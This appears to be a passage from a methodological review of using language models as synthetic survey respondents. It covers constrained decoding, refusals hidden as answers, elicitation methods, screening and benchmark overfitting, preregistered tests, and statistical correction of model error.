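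*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real programming case in which a model had to name a function that calculates the rank of a matrix. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to an old function that the current software no longer includes, 19.21% to the correct replacement, and 0.20% to an unrelated function whose name begins with the same word as the old one. Constrained decoding raised the unrelated function to 57.70%, because the model had already written the shared word before the decoding software blocked the rest of the old name. The paper's remedy is to let the decoding software go back and choose a different beginning when it has blocked most of the probability.

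*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that adjusts the probabilities in advance. It shows that the ideal correction multiplies each permitted token's probability by the chance that a free reply continuing from that token will be valid. In the survey example, this chance is 1 after "Agree" and 0.1 after "Not", so the corrected weights are 0.40 and 0.06, which again gives 87% "Agree".

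Calculating that chance exactly is usually impractical, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it from 1,000 free replies. The small model's inputs are the candidate token and the current state of the format checker. On 14 formats for a logic task, the KL divergence between the output and the language model's own conditional distribution was four to five times smaller with the main versions of their method than with ordinary constrained decoding. One version was also slightly faster. On four database queries the results were mixed, and ordinary constrained decoding was best on one.

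Özgü and colleagues did not test surveys. Their correction depends on the format but not the rest of the prompt, so one estimate shared by many personas would probably average over their different refusal rates. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues propose a slower method that doesn't need this estimate. It starts from a constrained answer, repeatedly rewrites the end of it, and accepts or rejects each rewrite according to the model's own probabilities.

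Survey questions have only a few permitted answers, so a simpler method works if the researcher can see the model's probabilities. The researcher calculates the probability of each permitted answer as a complete reply, then divides each one by their sum. In the example, 0.40 and 0.06 become 87% and 13%, the same result as rejection sampling but without repeated requests.

Single-letter or single-digit options avoid most of the distortion because no two of them begin the same way. Some distortion remains if the model would have continued after the letter. For example, constrained decoding would record "A person like this would say B" as an A.

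### How much the format itself changes the answers

On tasks with correct answers, asking for a format lowers accuracy more than enforcing it does. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports 61.5% accuracy for free-form replies, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of outputs in the requested format from 55.7% to 92.2%, a much larger change than the 1.6-point drop in accuracy.

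Opinion surveys have no wrong answers, so accuracy can't reveal a shift in the responses. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used prompts without wrong answers and found that asking for structured output, without blocking any tokens, changed which answers the models gave and made them less varied. Asking for a format could therefore add to variance compression in a survey simulation even if every reply were valid.

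*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) recommends letting the model draft an answer freely before the software enforces the format. After the draft, the permitted tokens have more of the probability, so enforcing the format distorts the answer less. This works well when the model gives an answer but not in the required format. If the draft is a refusal, the second step still turns it into one of the options.

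### Reading probabilities or asking for them

A researcher can also read the probability that the model assigns to the first token of each option instead of sampling an answer. The prompt stops where the answer would begin, and the result is a distribution over the options for each persona. *Population Fidelity* (2026) does this with prompts written as interviews, then rescales the probabilities of the valid options to add up to 1.

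Rescaling is another way of excluding invalid outputs. If a model gives A a probability of 0.02, B 0.01, and other openings such as "As an AI" 0.97, the recorded result is 67% A and 33% B. A model that gave A 0.67 and B 0.33 would produce the same record. Reporting the discarded probability distinguishes the two cases. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, calls this probability the masked mass.

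The other approach is to ask the model to state a percentage for every option. This verbalized distribution is the model's forecast of how such a person would answer, and it can give weight to options that the model never chooses when it answers directly. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found, on questions that allow several answers, options that no synthetic respondent chose.

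### A comparison of eight methods

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting survey answers from language models, using 32 million simulated responses. They took vote choice from one US and two German election surveys, and seven questions on social change from a Pew panel. They used ten open-weight models, all versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, counting the two Qwen models twice because each ran with and without reasoning. They tested each method with the options written as full text and as letters or numbers, in the original order and reversed.

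They scored individual answers with an accuracy measure that weights each option equally. For subgroups, such as women or people from one state, they measured the distance between the human and simulated distributions. The table shows how much each method improved on first-token probabilities, in standard deviations of the scores across all four surveys.

| Method | What the researcher records | Individuals | Subgroups |
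|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Probability of each option's first token | 0 | 0 |
| First-token restricted | The same, with all other tokens blocked | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Answer prefix | The same, after a fixed opening such as "My answer is" | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Restricted choice | One option, in an enforced format | 1.54 | 0.85 |
| Restricted reasoning | Written reasoning, then one option | 1.58 | 1.09 |
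| Verbalized distribution | A percentage for every option | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| Open-ended classification | A free reply that the same model assigns to one option | 1.44 | 0.88 |
| Open-ended distribution | A free reply that the same model turns into percentages | 1.27 | 1.10 |

Restricted formats did best for individuals, and verbalized distributions did best for subgroups. The methods based on token probabilities did poorly on both and were less stable. Among the larger models, the agreement score for answers across the four presentations of the options was 0.27 when using first-token probabilities and 0.74 when using restricted choice, where 1 is perfect. Free text followed by classification was about as stable as restricted choice but took far more computing time. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

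The gain varied by survey. For the 2017 German election, switching from first-token probabilities to restricted choice raised the individual score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Pew questions, the gain was 0.015 and not significant. The verbalized distribution's advantage for subgroups was large in Germany but not significant for the US vote. The evidence for the ranking therefore comes mainly from German vote choice, with models from 2025 or earlier.

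Part of the gap in individual-level scores arises because Ahnert and colleagues count invalid answers as wrong, and token-probability methods produced more of them. Enforced formats avoid this penalty because they don't produce invalid answers, and when the software turns a refusal into a guess, the guess may be correct.

The subgroup analysis excluded runs with more than 10% invalid answers, which should have favored the token-probability methods by removing their worst runs. They still did poorly, so invalid answers are not the only reason for their weakness.

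### Forecasts that differ from the model's own answers

Verbalized distributions perform well, but it is unclear what they measure. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three open models to predict the opinions of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability, which the model would have chosen at temperature zero.

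The stated percentages matched the human distributions better overall, with alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for token probabilities (1 is a perfect match). Both methods were about equally good at identifying the most popular answer, so the advantage came from better matching the spread of human answers. Token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options, while the stated percentages were spread slightly more evenly than the human answers.

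A uniform guess, which gives every answer the same percentage, scores well wherever people are evenly divided. One model's stated percentages matched opinion in Mongolia second best of the 66 places, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinion being close to an even split. Tests of this method therefore need a uniform guess as a baseline.

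They also propose a weighted mix of the two distributions. Across six models and three datasets, the mix raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the total variation distance to the human data from 28.8% to 33.8%. The mix is therefore useful for predicting how the model will behave when it plays a person, but there is little reason to use it only to estimate how a population divides.

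### Scoring free text by similarity

Semantic similarity rating lets the model reply in its own words and converts the reply into a distribution over the scale. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Maier and colleagues at two companies developed the method for questions about buying products, and described it in 2025. In Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, the procedure has four steps:

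1. Write a reference statement for each scale point, from "very unlikely to buy" to "very likely to buy".
2. Ask the synthetic respondent how likely it is to buy the product, and collect a short reply.
3. Calculate the similarity s_r between the reply's embedding and that of each reference statement r.
4. Subtract the lowest similarity from all five, and divide by the total.

The resulting probability for scale point r is

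p_r = (s_r − s_min) / Σ_j (s_j − s_min)

If the similarities are 0.40, 0.44, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.56, the distribution is 0%, 8%, 21%, 38% and 33%, with a mean of 3.96. Without the subtraction, the distribution would be almost flat, because embeddings of statements on the same topic are similar. The researchers averaged the results over six sets of reference statements.

Semantic similarity rating was tested on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. When GPT-4o gave a number directly, it mostly chose 3, while people mostly chose 4 or 5. The average similarity between the two distributions, defined as 1 minus the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, was 0.26. Semantic similarity rating raised this to 0.88. Asking the same model to convert its own text into a number gave 0.72.

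Maier and colleagues' main result is that the method reached 90% of human retest reliability. They split each survey's participants into random halves and correlated the 57 average ratings between the halves. The correlation between synthetic and human averages was 90% as high. The 90% figure measures how well the model ranks products, not how many individual answers matched.

In one run with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the prompts contained no demographic information. The similarity of the distributions rose to 0.91, but the model reached only about 50% of the retest reliability, compared with 92% when the prompts included it. Generic positive answers were enough to match the distribution because people liked nearly all the products.

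Seven of the nine authors work at PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and two at Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products. They also adjusted the reference statements by hand for these 57 surveys, and acknowledge that performance on other surveys is unknown. The 90% figure is therefore likely too high for a new topic.

Independent tests are fewer and less favorable. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) used 69 texts with a known intended rating in eight subject areas. The method came within one point of the intended rating 91% of the time and matched it exactly 65% to 67% of the time. A second embedding model reached 77%, while language models that rated the texts directly reached 83% to 87%. Exact matches ranged from 33% to 90% by subject, and everyday reference statements did 29 percentage points better than formal ones. The test used no human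 survey data, so it evaluates only the scoring step.

Semantic similarity rating brought only partial improvement when tested against people's answers. For brand ratings, *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins*, from the German market research institute NIM, found that the method produced more varied answers than direct ratings did, but they were still too positive and less varied than people's. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, by Pandey and Jajoo (2026) of the company Kairosity, used the method in a sunscreen test with 94 Indian women. The generated reasons often repeated the product description instead of recovering why a person would accept or reject the product, which better scoring can't correct.

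The formula also returns a distribution for any text, including a refusal. "As an AI, I don't buy products" might have similarities of 0.21, 0.20, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.21. The subtraction magnifies these differences into 25%, 0%, 50%, 0% and 25%, which looks like a moderate opinion. Researchers need to remove or count refusals before scoring the text.

### Clipping and imputation

Clipping can hide a misread scale in a language model's answers, but it suits forecasts from a regression. Pandey and Jajoo clip their regression forecasts to the scale from 1 to 5, and little is lost by lowering a forecast of 5.3 to 5 for someone very likely to answer 5.

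Imputation fills each gap using valid answers, and the result depends on which answers it uses. In the example of groups A and B, filling every gap with the overall mean keeps the biased mean of 3.81 and reduces the standard deviation from 0.84 to 0.77. Filling each gap with its group's mean restores the correct mean of 3.60, but the standard deviation is 0.97 instead of 1.00 because the filled-in answers don't vary. Drawing a random valid answer from the same group avoids this loss of variation and, in expectation, gives the same distribution as asking again.

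### Offering a "don't know" option

A "don't know" option gives the model a valid way not to answer, and adds a category to the simulated distribution. The loneliness and pre-testing studies found that models seldom use it as often as people do. The survey company Verasight listed "Don't know/not sure" among the answers in a prompt about presidential approval. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the model gave essentially no "don't know" answers to a question about local zoning rules.

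Outside surveys, some models choose a "don't know" option too often. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to knowledge questions that all had a correct answer. A model with 135 million parameters chose it on 31% to 37% of questions, depending on the test, and one with 1.7 billion parameters on 1% to 13%. How often a model says it doesn't know is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain a simulated person would be.

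The position of the option also matters. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) put the "unknown" option in each of the three answer positions in a test of social bias. On 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining because of position alone. The overall abstention rate changed by less than three percentage points, so it did not show most of the switching.

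Evidence is mixed on whether the option changes the other answers. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), also a study of bias tests, found that a neutral option rarely shifted the models' preferences by more than five percentage points. Kreutner and colleagues' stability figures for small models suggest larger effects in questionnaires. A researcher can check this by running a subset of personas with and without the option.

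People can also avoid giving an opinion when a question has no "don't know" option. Huang and Lee cite a 2014 article by Sturgis, Roberts and Smith on respondents who choose "neither agree nor disagree" to mean "I don't know". Some of the 26% of people who gave a neutral answer to Huang and Lee's vaccine question may have had no opinion. If so, offering "don't know" only to the model would put the same kind of response in different categories for people and for the model.

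### What a valid answer can conceal

A validity rate of 100% can mean that the model answered every question, or that the method turned its refusals into answers. In the constrained decoding example, 54 of every 60 "Not sure" answers would have been refusals. A researcher who sees only the final data would conclude that the simulated people are undecided.

Forced answers can also create false differences between groups. Suppose the model never refuses for a second persona, and answers "Agree" 87% of the time and "Not sure" 13% of the time. The first persona's answers split the same way when the model doesn't refuse, but constrained decoding records "Not sure" 60% of the time for the first persona and 13% for the second. The sample keeps its intended mix of personas, but the refusals appear as a difference in certainty.

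The same can happen between experimental conditions. In one experiment that *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* repeated, six models often gave no answer in the control conditions. Forcing an answer there would change the control results more than the treatment results, and the difference would look like a treatment effect. The paper found that the pattern of missing answers depended more on the experiment than on the model family, so a model that answers reliably in one study may not do so in the next.

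An output can have the correct format but contain no opinion. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) asked four OpenAI models for the probability that each person voted and for that person's party preferences. Every output had the correct structure, but the smaller models often gave every party a probability of zero, and they tended to do this for people they also gave no chance of voting. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of respondents no chance of voting, while the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never gave anyone a probability of zero.

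To find out how many refusals a method hides, a researcher can run some of the personas from every group and condition without restrictions and count the refusals. Where token probabilities are available, the total probability of the tokens that the restriction excludes can be used to detect the same problem without additional requests. An enforced format can also include an option for declining to answer, separate from the simulated respondent's "don't know", though adding it may change the other answers.

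## Selecting synthetic respondents to fit the human data, or correcting the estimate

Researchers sometimes remove synthetic respondents whose answers are individually valid but contradict one another or stop partway through the questionnaire. They may also choose the model, prompt and exclusion rule that bring the sample closest to the human data. Both practices can make a simulation look better than it is. The alternative is to leave the synthetic answers as they are, measure their error against the answers of some real people, and subtract that error from the estimate.

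### Screening whole respondents

Qualtrics' article *Testing Synthetic Data Against Academic Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such screen. Its author, Derrick McLean, is a product scientist at Qualtrics, a survey software company that sells the synthetic panel the article tests. The market research site Greenbook published the article as partner content.

The test repeated an 11-question survey about Google Search. Qualtrics requested 600 synthetic respondents and removed 16 (2.7%) because they were incomplete, broke the survey's logic or contradicted themselves. It also removed 102 of 620 people (16.5%) who did not meet its usual quality criteria, which the article does not list. It then matched the synthetic respondents to the people on age, gender and how often they used Google Search, which removed another 66 synthetic respondents and left 518 in each sample. How often someone uses Google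 Search is itself a survey answer, and among the human respondents it was correlated with six of the eight attitudes under study, so matching partly selected synthetic respondents by their answers.

After these steps, the answers from Qualtrics' model differed from people's by 0.07 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Gemini. On a five-point scale, removing 16 of 600 respondents can move a mean by at most 0.11 points, but removing 102 of 620 people can move it by up to 0.66. The real shifts were probably much smaller, but the article gives no results for the unscreened samples, so readers can't tell how much the screening contributed to the match.

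Survey companies remove inconsistent people because contradictions can be a sign that someone isn't reading the questions. But attentive people contradict themselves too. Chidichimo and colleagues measured how often, and compared the results with nine models:

| Behavior | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer to a repeated personality question | 73% | 54% to 99%, with seven models above people |
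| Gives the same answer to a reworded question | 85% | 90% for Llama 4 Scout, 100% for the other eight |
| Endorses both a statement and its opposite, or rejects both | 8% | 21% for Llama 4 Scout, 24% for Qwen |
| Reports less belief in a claim at some point as scientific agreement rises | 48% | 0% for all nine |

Excluding everyone in the last row would remove almost half the people and no synthetic respondents. Even at the 8% rate, 57% of people would contradict themselves at least once in a questionnaire with ten pairs of opposite statements, assuming independent errors (1 − 0.92^10).

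Screening can make even a perfect simulation less accurate. Suppose 1,000 people rate a statement and its opposite on a five-point scale. 400 people answer 3 to both, 450 answer 4 to one and 2 to the other, and 150 contradict themselves by answering 4 to both or 2 to both. The last two groups each split evenly between their two possible pairs of answers. A model reproduces all these answers exactly, and the researcher then removes the 150 synthetic respondents who contradict themselves.

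| | People | Synthetic respondents after the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,000 | 850 |
| Standard deviation of each question | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between the questions (second one reversed) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly the questions in a scale correlate, and researchers usually treat a high value as a sign of good data. Here it is higher only because the screen removed respondents who contradicted themselves, which is normal human behavior. The spread shrinks because respondents who answer 3 to everything never contradict themselves, so the screen removes only respondents with an opinion. Chidichimo and colleagues warn that unusually high reliability can mean that a model's answers are too similar, and they count it as an error when a model contradicts itself either more or less often than people do.

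It is safer to apply the same screen to the human and synthetic samples and report the results with and without it. If the screen is meant to catch contradictions, the researcher can instead keep all respondents and compare the contradiction rates, since a difference between them is a finding about the model.

### How much the settings change the result

An exclusion rule is only one of the choices behind a synthetic sample. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much four others matter. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measures the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compares gut feelings toward African Americans and European Americans. Cummins simulated the same 85 people with 252 configurations, which combined:

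- nine models
- four temperatures, or two levels of reasoning effort for models that have that setting
- no demographic information, age and gender only, or an extensive profile
- all the questions in one prompt, one prompt per scale, or one prompt per question

A researcher could defend almost any of these combinations, but the correlation between the two scales ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations, compared with 0.26 among people. The closest result, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 with extensive profiles and one question per prompt. With the other settings unchanged, the correlation was 0.00 at temperature 0.5 and −0.18 at temperature 1.5.

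No configuration was best on every measure. Configurations that ranked people more accurately on the belief scale tended to have slightly larger errors in the correlation between the scales. A configuration's fit to the distribution of answers on one scale was not significantly related to its fit on the other.

The human benchmark was also noisy. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The typical difference between a simulation and a human half was 0.26, so the average configuration did about as well as a second small group of people. Noise in the human data doesn't explain why the configurations differed so much from one another. The 31 usable configurations at temperature 0, where answers vary least from run to run, also produced correlations from −0.40 to 0.78.

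Exclusions affected which configurations could be compared. Cummins removed a simulated person if any answer was invalid, which excluded only 267 of 21,420 people. But 20 of the 252 configurations have no correlation between the scales, mostly because every simulated person had the same score on at least one scale. The published range therefore leaves out the most extreme cases of variance compression.

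In a second study, Cummins applied the procedure to Study 3 of Argyle and colleagues' 2023 paper, which had tested whether GPT-3 reproduced the relationships among survey answers. For each of 500 participants in the 2016 American National Election Studies, a model predicted one answer from the person's other answers. Cummins calculated Cramér's V for every pair of the eleven items, once for people and once for the simulation, and correlated the two lists. Across 66 configurations, this correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 data. But the values of V from the configuration with the highest correlation differed from the human values by 0.09 on average, versus 0.05 for the original data.

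Only 53 of the 66 configurations gave a usable result, because some models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. Leaving out those three items made all 66 usable, and the range became 0.01 to 0.86. One configuration that counted as usable had complete answers for just 6 of the 500 people.

### When the settings are fitted to the benchmark

If a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one that best matches the human data, part of the match is luck. Suppose ten exclusion rules all leave a sample whose true distance from the human population is 0.10, and chance independently shifts each measured distance by about 0.03. The smallest of the ten measured distances will average about 0.05, but the rule that produced it is no better than the others, and its measured distance on new data will average about 0.10.

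Something like this happened in the repeated splits of Cummins' 85 people. On average, 45% of the configurations came closer to one half's correlation than the other half did. But at least one configuration did so in 99.7% of the splits, so a researcher free to choose could nearly always report a simulation that came closer than real people did. The configuration that won most often used no demographic information, so it wasn't simulating anyone in particular.

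A rule can also match the benchmark because it hides an error. In the earlier example with groups A and B, dropping the invalid outputs brings the estimate closer to the human mean than asking again does, but only because it removes most of the model's low answers for group B. A researcher who chooses the rule that matches best will drop the outputs, and the match will disappear on any question where group B refuses less often or the model's error is in the opposite direction. Adjusting a parser until the distributions agree can hide errors in the same way.

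The remedy is to choose the settings on one part of the human data and measure agreement on another. Cummins tested this by randomly splitting each study's participants in half. For the two scales, the configuration that did best in the first half missed the human correlation by only 0.003. In the second half, the same configuration gave a correlation of −0.02, compared with 0.36 for the human participants, an error of 0.38. For the election data, which had about six times as many people, the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

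Testing on held-out people shows whether the chosen settings were fitted to the quirks of one sample. But those people answer the same questions, and a researcher usually wants to simulate responses to questions that nobody has answered yet. Settings that do well on one set of questions may not do well on another. GPT-3.5 with full information at temperature 1.5 did best in the election study, but it was only at the 27th percentile for the correlation between the two scales. The settings, including the parser and the exclusion rule, therefore need testing on held-out questions similar to those the researcher plans to ask. The researcher can use those questions for only one test, because adjusting the settings after seeing the result makes the questions part of the benchmark.

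### Fixing everything before the human survey

The strictest version of this test is to make the predictions before any human answers exist. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, published in November 2026, did this with the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of the city and the surrounding county. In July 2026, before that year's survey began, the researchers publicly registered their predictions for 22 questions that had not been in the 2025 survey, along with the tests and thresholds. They used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 respondents, each based on a real participant from 2025 whose answers to 258 questions were included in the prompt. The 2026 survey was answered by 1,161 people.

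The study was meant to help survey designers choose among draft questions, so it tested whether the simulation ranked the questions correctly, for example by average answer. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and real results. It also gives the rank correlation between two random halves of the human sample, which indicates how well a very good prediction could do.

| Ranking of questions by | Simulation | Two human halves | Passed the registered threshold |
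|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 | No |
| City–county difference | 0.88 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Black–White difference | 0.68 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 | Yes, after a correction |
| Conservative–liberal difference | 0.08 | 0.35 | No |

Two simple statistical predictions from the 2025 answers had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19 for the average answer. The researchers had chosen GPT-4.1 over six other models in a pilot on the 2024 survey, where its correlation was 0.76, so most of the advantage it was selected for carried over to new questions.

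The simulation was much worse at predicting the answers themselves. Its answer distributions differed significantly from people's on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of synthetic respondents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of people. These results support using the method to rank draft questions but not to estimate how a population would answer them.

The exclusion rules had little effect here. Every question met the minimum of 10% valid answers, and only the cycling question, which every synthetic respondent answered with "Never", dropped out of the group comparisons. Those answers were nearly right on average, since few people cycled. But city residents cycled somewhat more than county residents (by 0.22 standard deviations), and because of the exclusion, the test left out the model's failure to predict this difference.

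The parser had a larger effect. After registering the predictions, the researchers found that their code had discarded valid answers to four questions, including some of the answer labels for a question about trust in Johns Hopkins University. They recalculated the predictions from the stored outputs alone and published both versions, so readers can see what changed. For employment, the rank correlation rose from 0.43, which missed the threshold, to 0.57, which passed it. For ideology, it fell from 0.36 to 0.08. The new parser is clearly better, but the employment result is the weakest of the four successes because it depends on a change to the registered plan.

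The study also shows how human answers can leak into a simulation. Six further questions on transportation had the same wording in the 2025 survey, so the prompts already contained each person's earlier answers. Every synthetic respondent with a valid 2025 answer repeated it exactly, and the distributions matched the 2026 survey because people's answers had hardly changed. The researchers kept these six questions out of the main test, since they would have been the best results if counted as predictions.

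### Subtracting the model's error

Correction, the calibration strategy that Hullman and colleagues describe, doesn't require a good match. With synthetic answers for the real people who took part and for a much larger group whose characteristics are known, the estimate of the population mean is

θ̂ = λ × (1/N) Σ_i ŷ_i + (1/n) Σ_j (y_j − λ ŷ_j)

Here ŷ_i are the synthetic answers for the N people in the large group, and y_j and ŷ_j are the real and synthetic answers for the n people who took part. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on the model. The estimate is the ordinary human average when λ = 0 and the synthetic average minus the model's average error when λ = 1.

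Suppose 100 people's answers average 3.40, the model's answers for those people average 3.70, and its answers for 5,000 others average 3.80. With λ = 1, the estimate is 3.80 + (3.40 − 3.70) = 3.50. With λ = 0.54, it is 0.54 × 3.80 + (3.40 − 0.54 × 3.70) ≈ 3.45.

The weight affects precision. If the large group doesn't include the people who took part, the variance of the estimate is

λ² Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − λŷ)/n

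Suppose the standard deviation is 1.1 for people's answers and 0.6 for the model's, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The estimate's variance is then smallest at λ = 0.54, where using 100 people plus the model gives about the same precision as using 110 people alone. With λ = 1, it gives about the same precision as using 102 people. If the model's answers were as spread out as people's, λ = 1 would make the estimate less precise than the 100 human answers alone, because subtracting the model's answers would add more noise than it removed.

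Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this method on a question about diet and two Pew panel questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. They generated answers in four ways, two with prompts and two with fine-tuning (further training on survey data), and used 100 human answers for the correction. They measured bias as the gap between the estimate and the full survey's mean, as a percentage of that mean.

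The abstract gives a bias of 24% to 86% without correction, but the 24% belongs to a baseline without a language model. The four model-based methods averaged 35% to 86%. Correction with the best λ reduced the bias to between 2.8% and 5.4%. The largest gain in effective sample size (the number of people who would give the same precision) was 14%, for one method on the diet question. Averaged over the three questions, the methods gained about 1% to 7%. With λ fixed at 1, every method lost precision, by 32% to 43% on average.

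Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the 100 human respondents. The average λ was 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain human averages, which are unbiased without any model. The living standards options run from 1 ("much better") to 5 ("much worse"), with "not sure" coded as 6, so the target mean counts "not sure" as worse than "much worse". Correction brings the estimate closer to the human mean, even if that mean is a poor summary of the answers.

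Krsteski and colleagues point out that the correction loses its guarantee if it uses the same people as the fine-tuning, because the model's error is unusually small on people it was trained on. Choosing a prompt or an exclusion rule using the same people as the correction causes a milder form of this problem. With 1,000 human answers, bias was lowest when 200 went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction.

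### How many people a correction can save

The formula also gives an upper limit on the savings. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, show that correction can reduce the variance of an estimated mean by at most

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between people's real answers and the synthetic answers for the same people. With a correlation of 0.3 and a very large synthetic group, the limit is 9%. A model that reproduces the average perfectly but can't predict who is above or below it has a ρ of zero and saves nothing.

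Wang and colleagues tested digital twins, synthetic respondents that each represent a particular real person and draw on a large amount of information about them. The data came from a panel of 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions and taken part in well-known psychology experiments. For 12 experiments, the team calculated ρ within each experimental condition so that the treatment effect would not inflate it. The median was 0.03, and ρ exceeded 0.10 in only two experiments.

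In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice changes people's decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their twins, but ρ was 0.003. The highest ρ, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' effect had the wrong sign. Matching the average result therefore does not imply being useful for correction, or the reverse.

They also tested whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned sample. That requires a ρ of at least 0.32 (√0.1), which none of the experiments reached. The twins never made up the shortfall in 500 simulated attempts per experiment at the full study size.

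Correction was better at removing bias than at adding precision. In a second test, six models predicted how far American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, a question for which party membership should be informative. With 500 human answers, correction reduced the average error of GPT-5.4 from 26 points to 4 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 75 to 7. But when the researchers had to estimate λ from small samples, the corrected estimates were often less precise than those from the human data alone. The researchers also applied a correction from one group of people to another that had never answered the questions. This assumes that the model makes the same errors in both groups, which they could not check without answers from the second group.

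Another approach adds the synthetic answers to the human ones but gives them less weight. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference*, count each human answer as 1 and each synthetic answer as λ. With n people and k synthetic respondents, the estimate is

(n ȳ + λ k ȳ_S) / (n + λ k)

where ȳ and ȳ_S are the human and synthetic means. Unlike correction, this does not remove the model's error. If 50 people are combined with 200 synthetic respondents at a weight of 0.2, the synthetic answers count as 40 people and supply 40/90, or 44%, of the estimate. A model that is 0.15 points too high makes the estimate 0.07 too high.

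The method therefore limits how much synthetic data the researcher may add. As in the earlier procedure for choosing the number of synthetic respondents, the researcher sets the limit using past questions with many human answers. For each weight, the researcher finds the largest k at which the confidence intervals still contain the human value often enough. Huang and Wang learned these limits on 60% of 235 questions from the World Values Survey and tested them on the other 40%. The intervals reached their target coverage of 90% at every weight. For most weights, they were 34% to 53% narrower than intervals based only on the 10, 30 or 50 human answers.

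That saving looks larger than it is because the human-only intervals include a safety margin, which guarantees coverage in small samples but makes the intervals unusually wide. For 50 people whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the formula gives ±0.54, while an ordinary 90% interval is about ±0.12. Narrowing the wider interval by 44% still leaves about ±0.30, so a researcher willing to use the ordinary interval would get a more precise answer from the 50 people alone. As in the earlier procedure, the guarantee holds on average over similar questions.

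### Does correction repair the bias from exclusion?

Correction removes exclusion bias if the researcher keeps the real answers of everyone in the human sample, including those whose synthetic counterparts gave invalid outputs, and handles invalid outputs the same way in both groups. This follows from the formula, but none of these studies examines invalid outputs.

Groups A and B again have human averages of 4 and 3, model averages of 4 and 2, and losses of 5% and 60%. The table shows three ways of correcting the estimate with λ = 1, ignoring sampling error.

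| Handling of invalid outputs | Model's mean, large group | Human mean, sample | Model's mean, sample | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the output and the person's real answer | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| Drop only the output | 3.81 | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Record the output as 3, the middle of the scale | 3.68 | 3.80 | 3.68 | 3.80 |

Dropping the person along with the invalid output leaves only 9.5% of the remaining pairs from group B, instead of 20%, and makes the corrected estimate of 3.90 worse than the uncorrected 3.81. The corrected estimate is then the mean for the kind of people whose personas produce valid outputs. The mistake is natural because the formula compares each person's real answer with a synthetic one, so a person without a synthetic answer seems to have no place in it.

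The simplest solution is to record a fixed number, such as 3, for every invalid output. The formula requires a prediction for every person, but a poor one only reduces precision and doesn't cause bias. Unlike weighting by validity rates, this also works when an output's validity depends on the answer it contains, or when a group has no valid outputs. It requires the human sample and the large group to come from the same population. If the human sample contains a smaller share of people from group B, the effects of invalid outputs differ between the sample and the large group and no longer cancel.

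The correction fixes only the quantity it is applied to. In the example, the overall mean is right, but the model's answers for group B are still a full point too low, and adjusting every answer by the same amount can't fix that. In the diet data, Krsteski and colleagues found that a single correction for everyone reduced the error in six of seven subgroups but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A study that reports results by group needs a separate correction for each group, with enough real people in each to estimate it.

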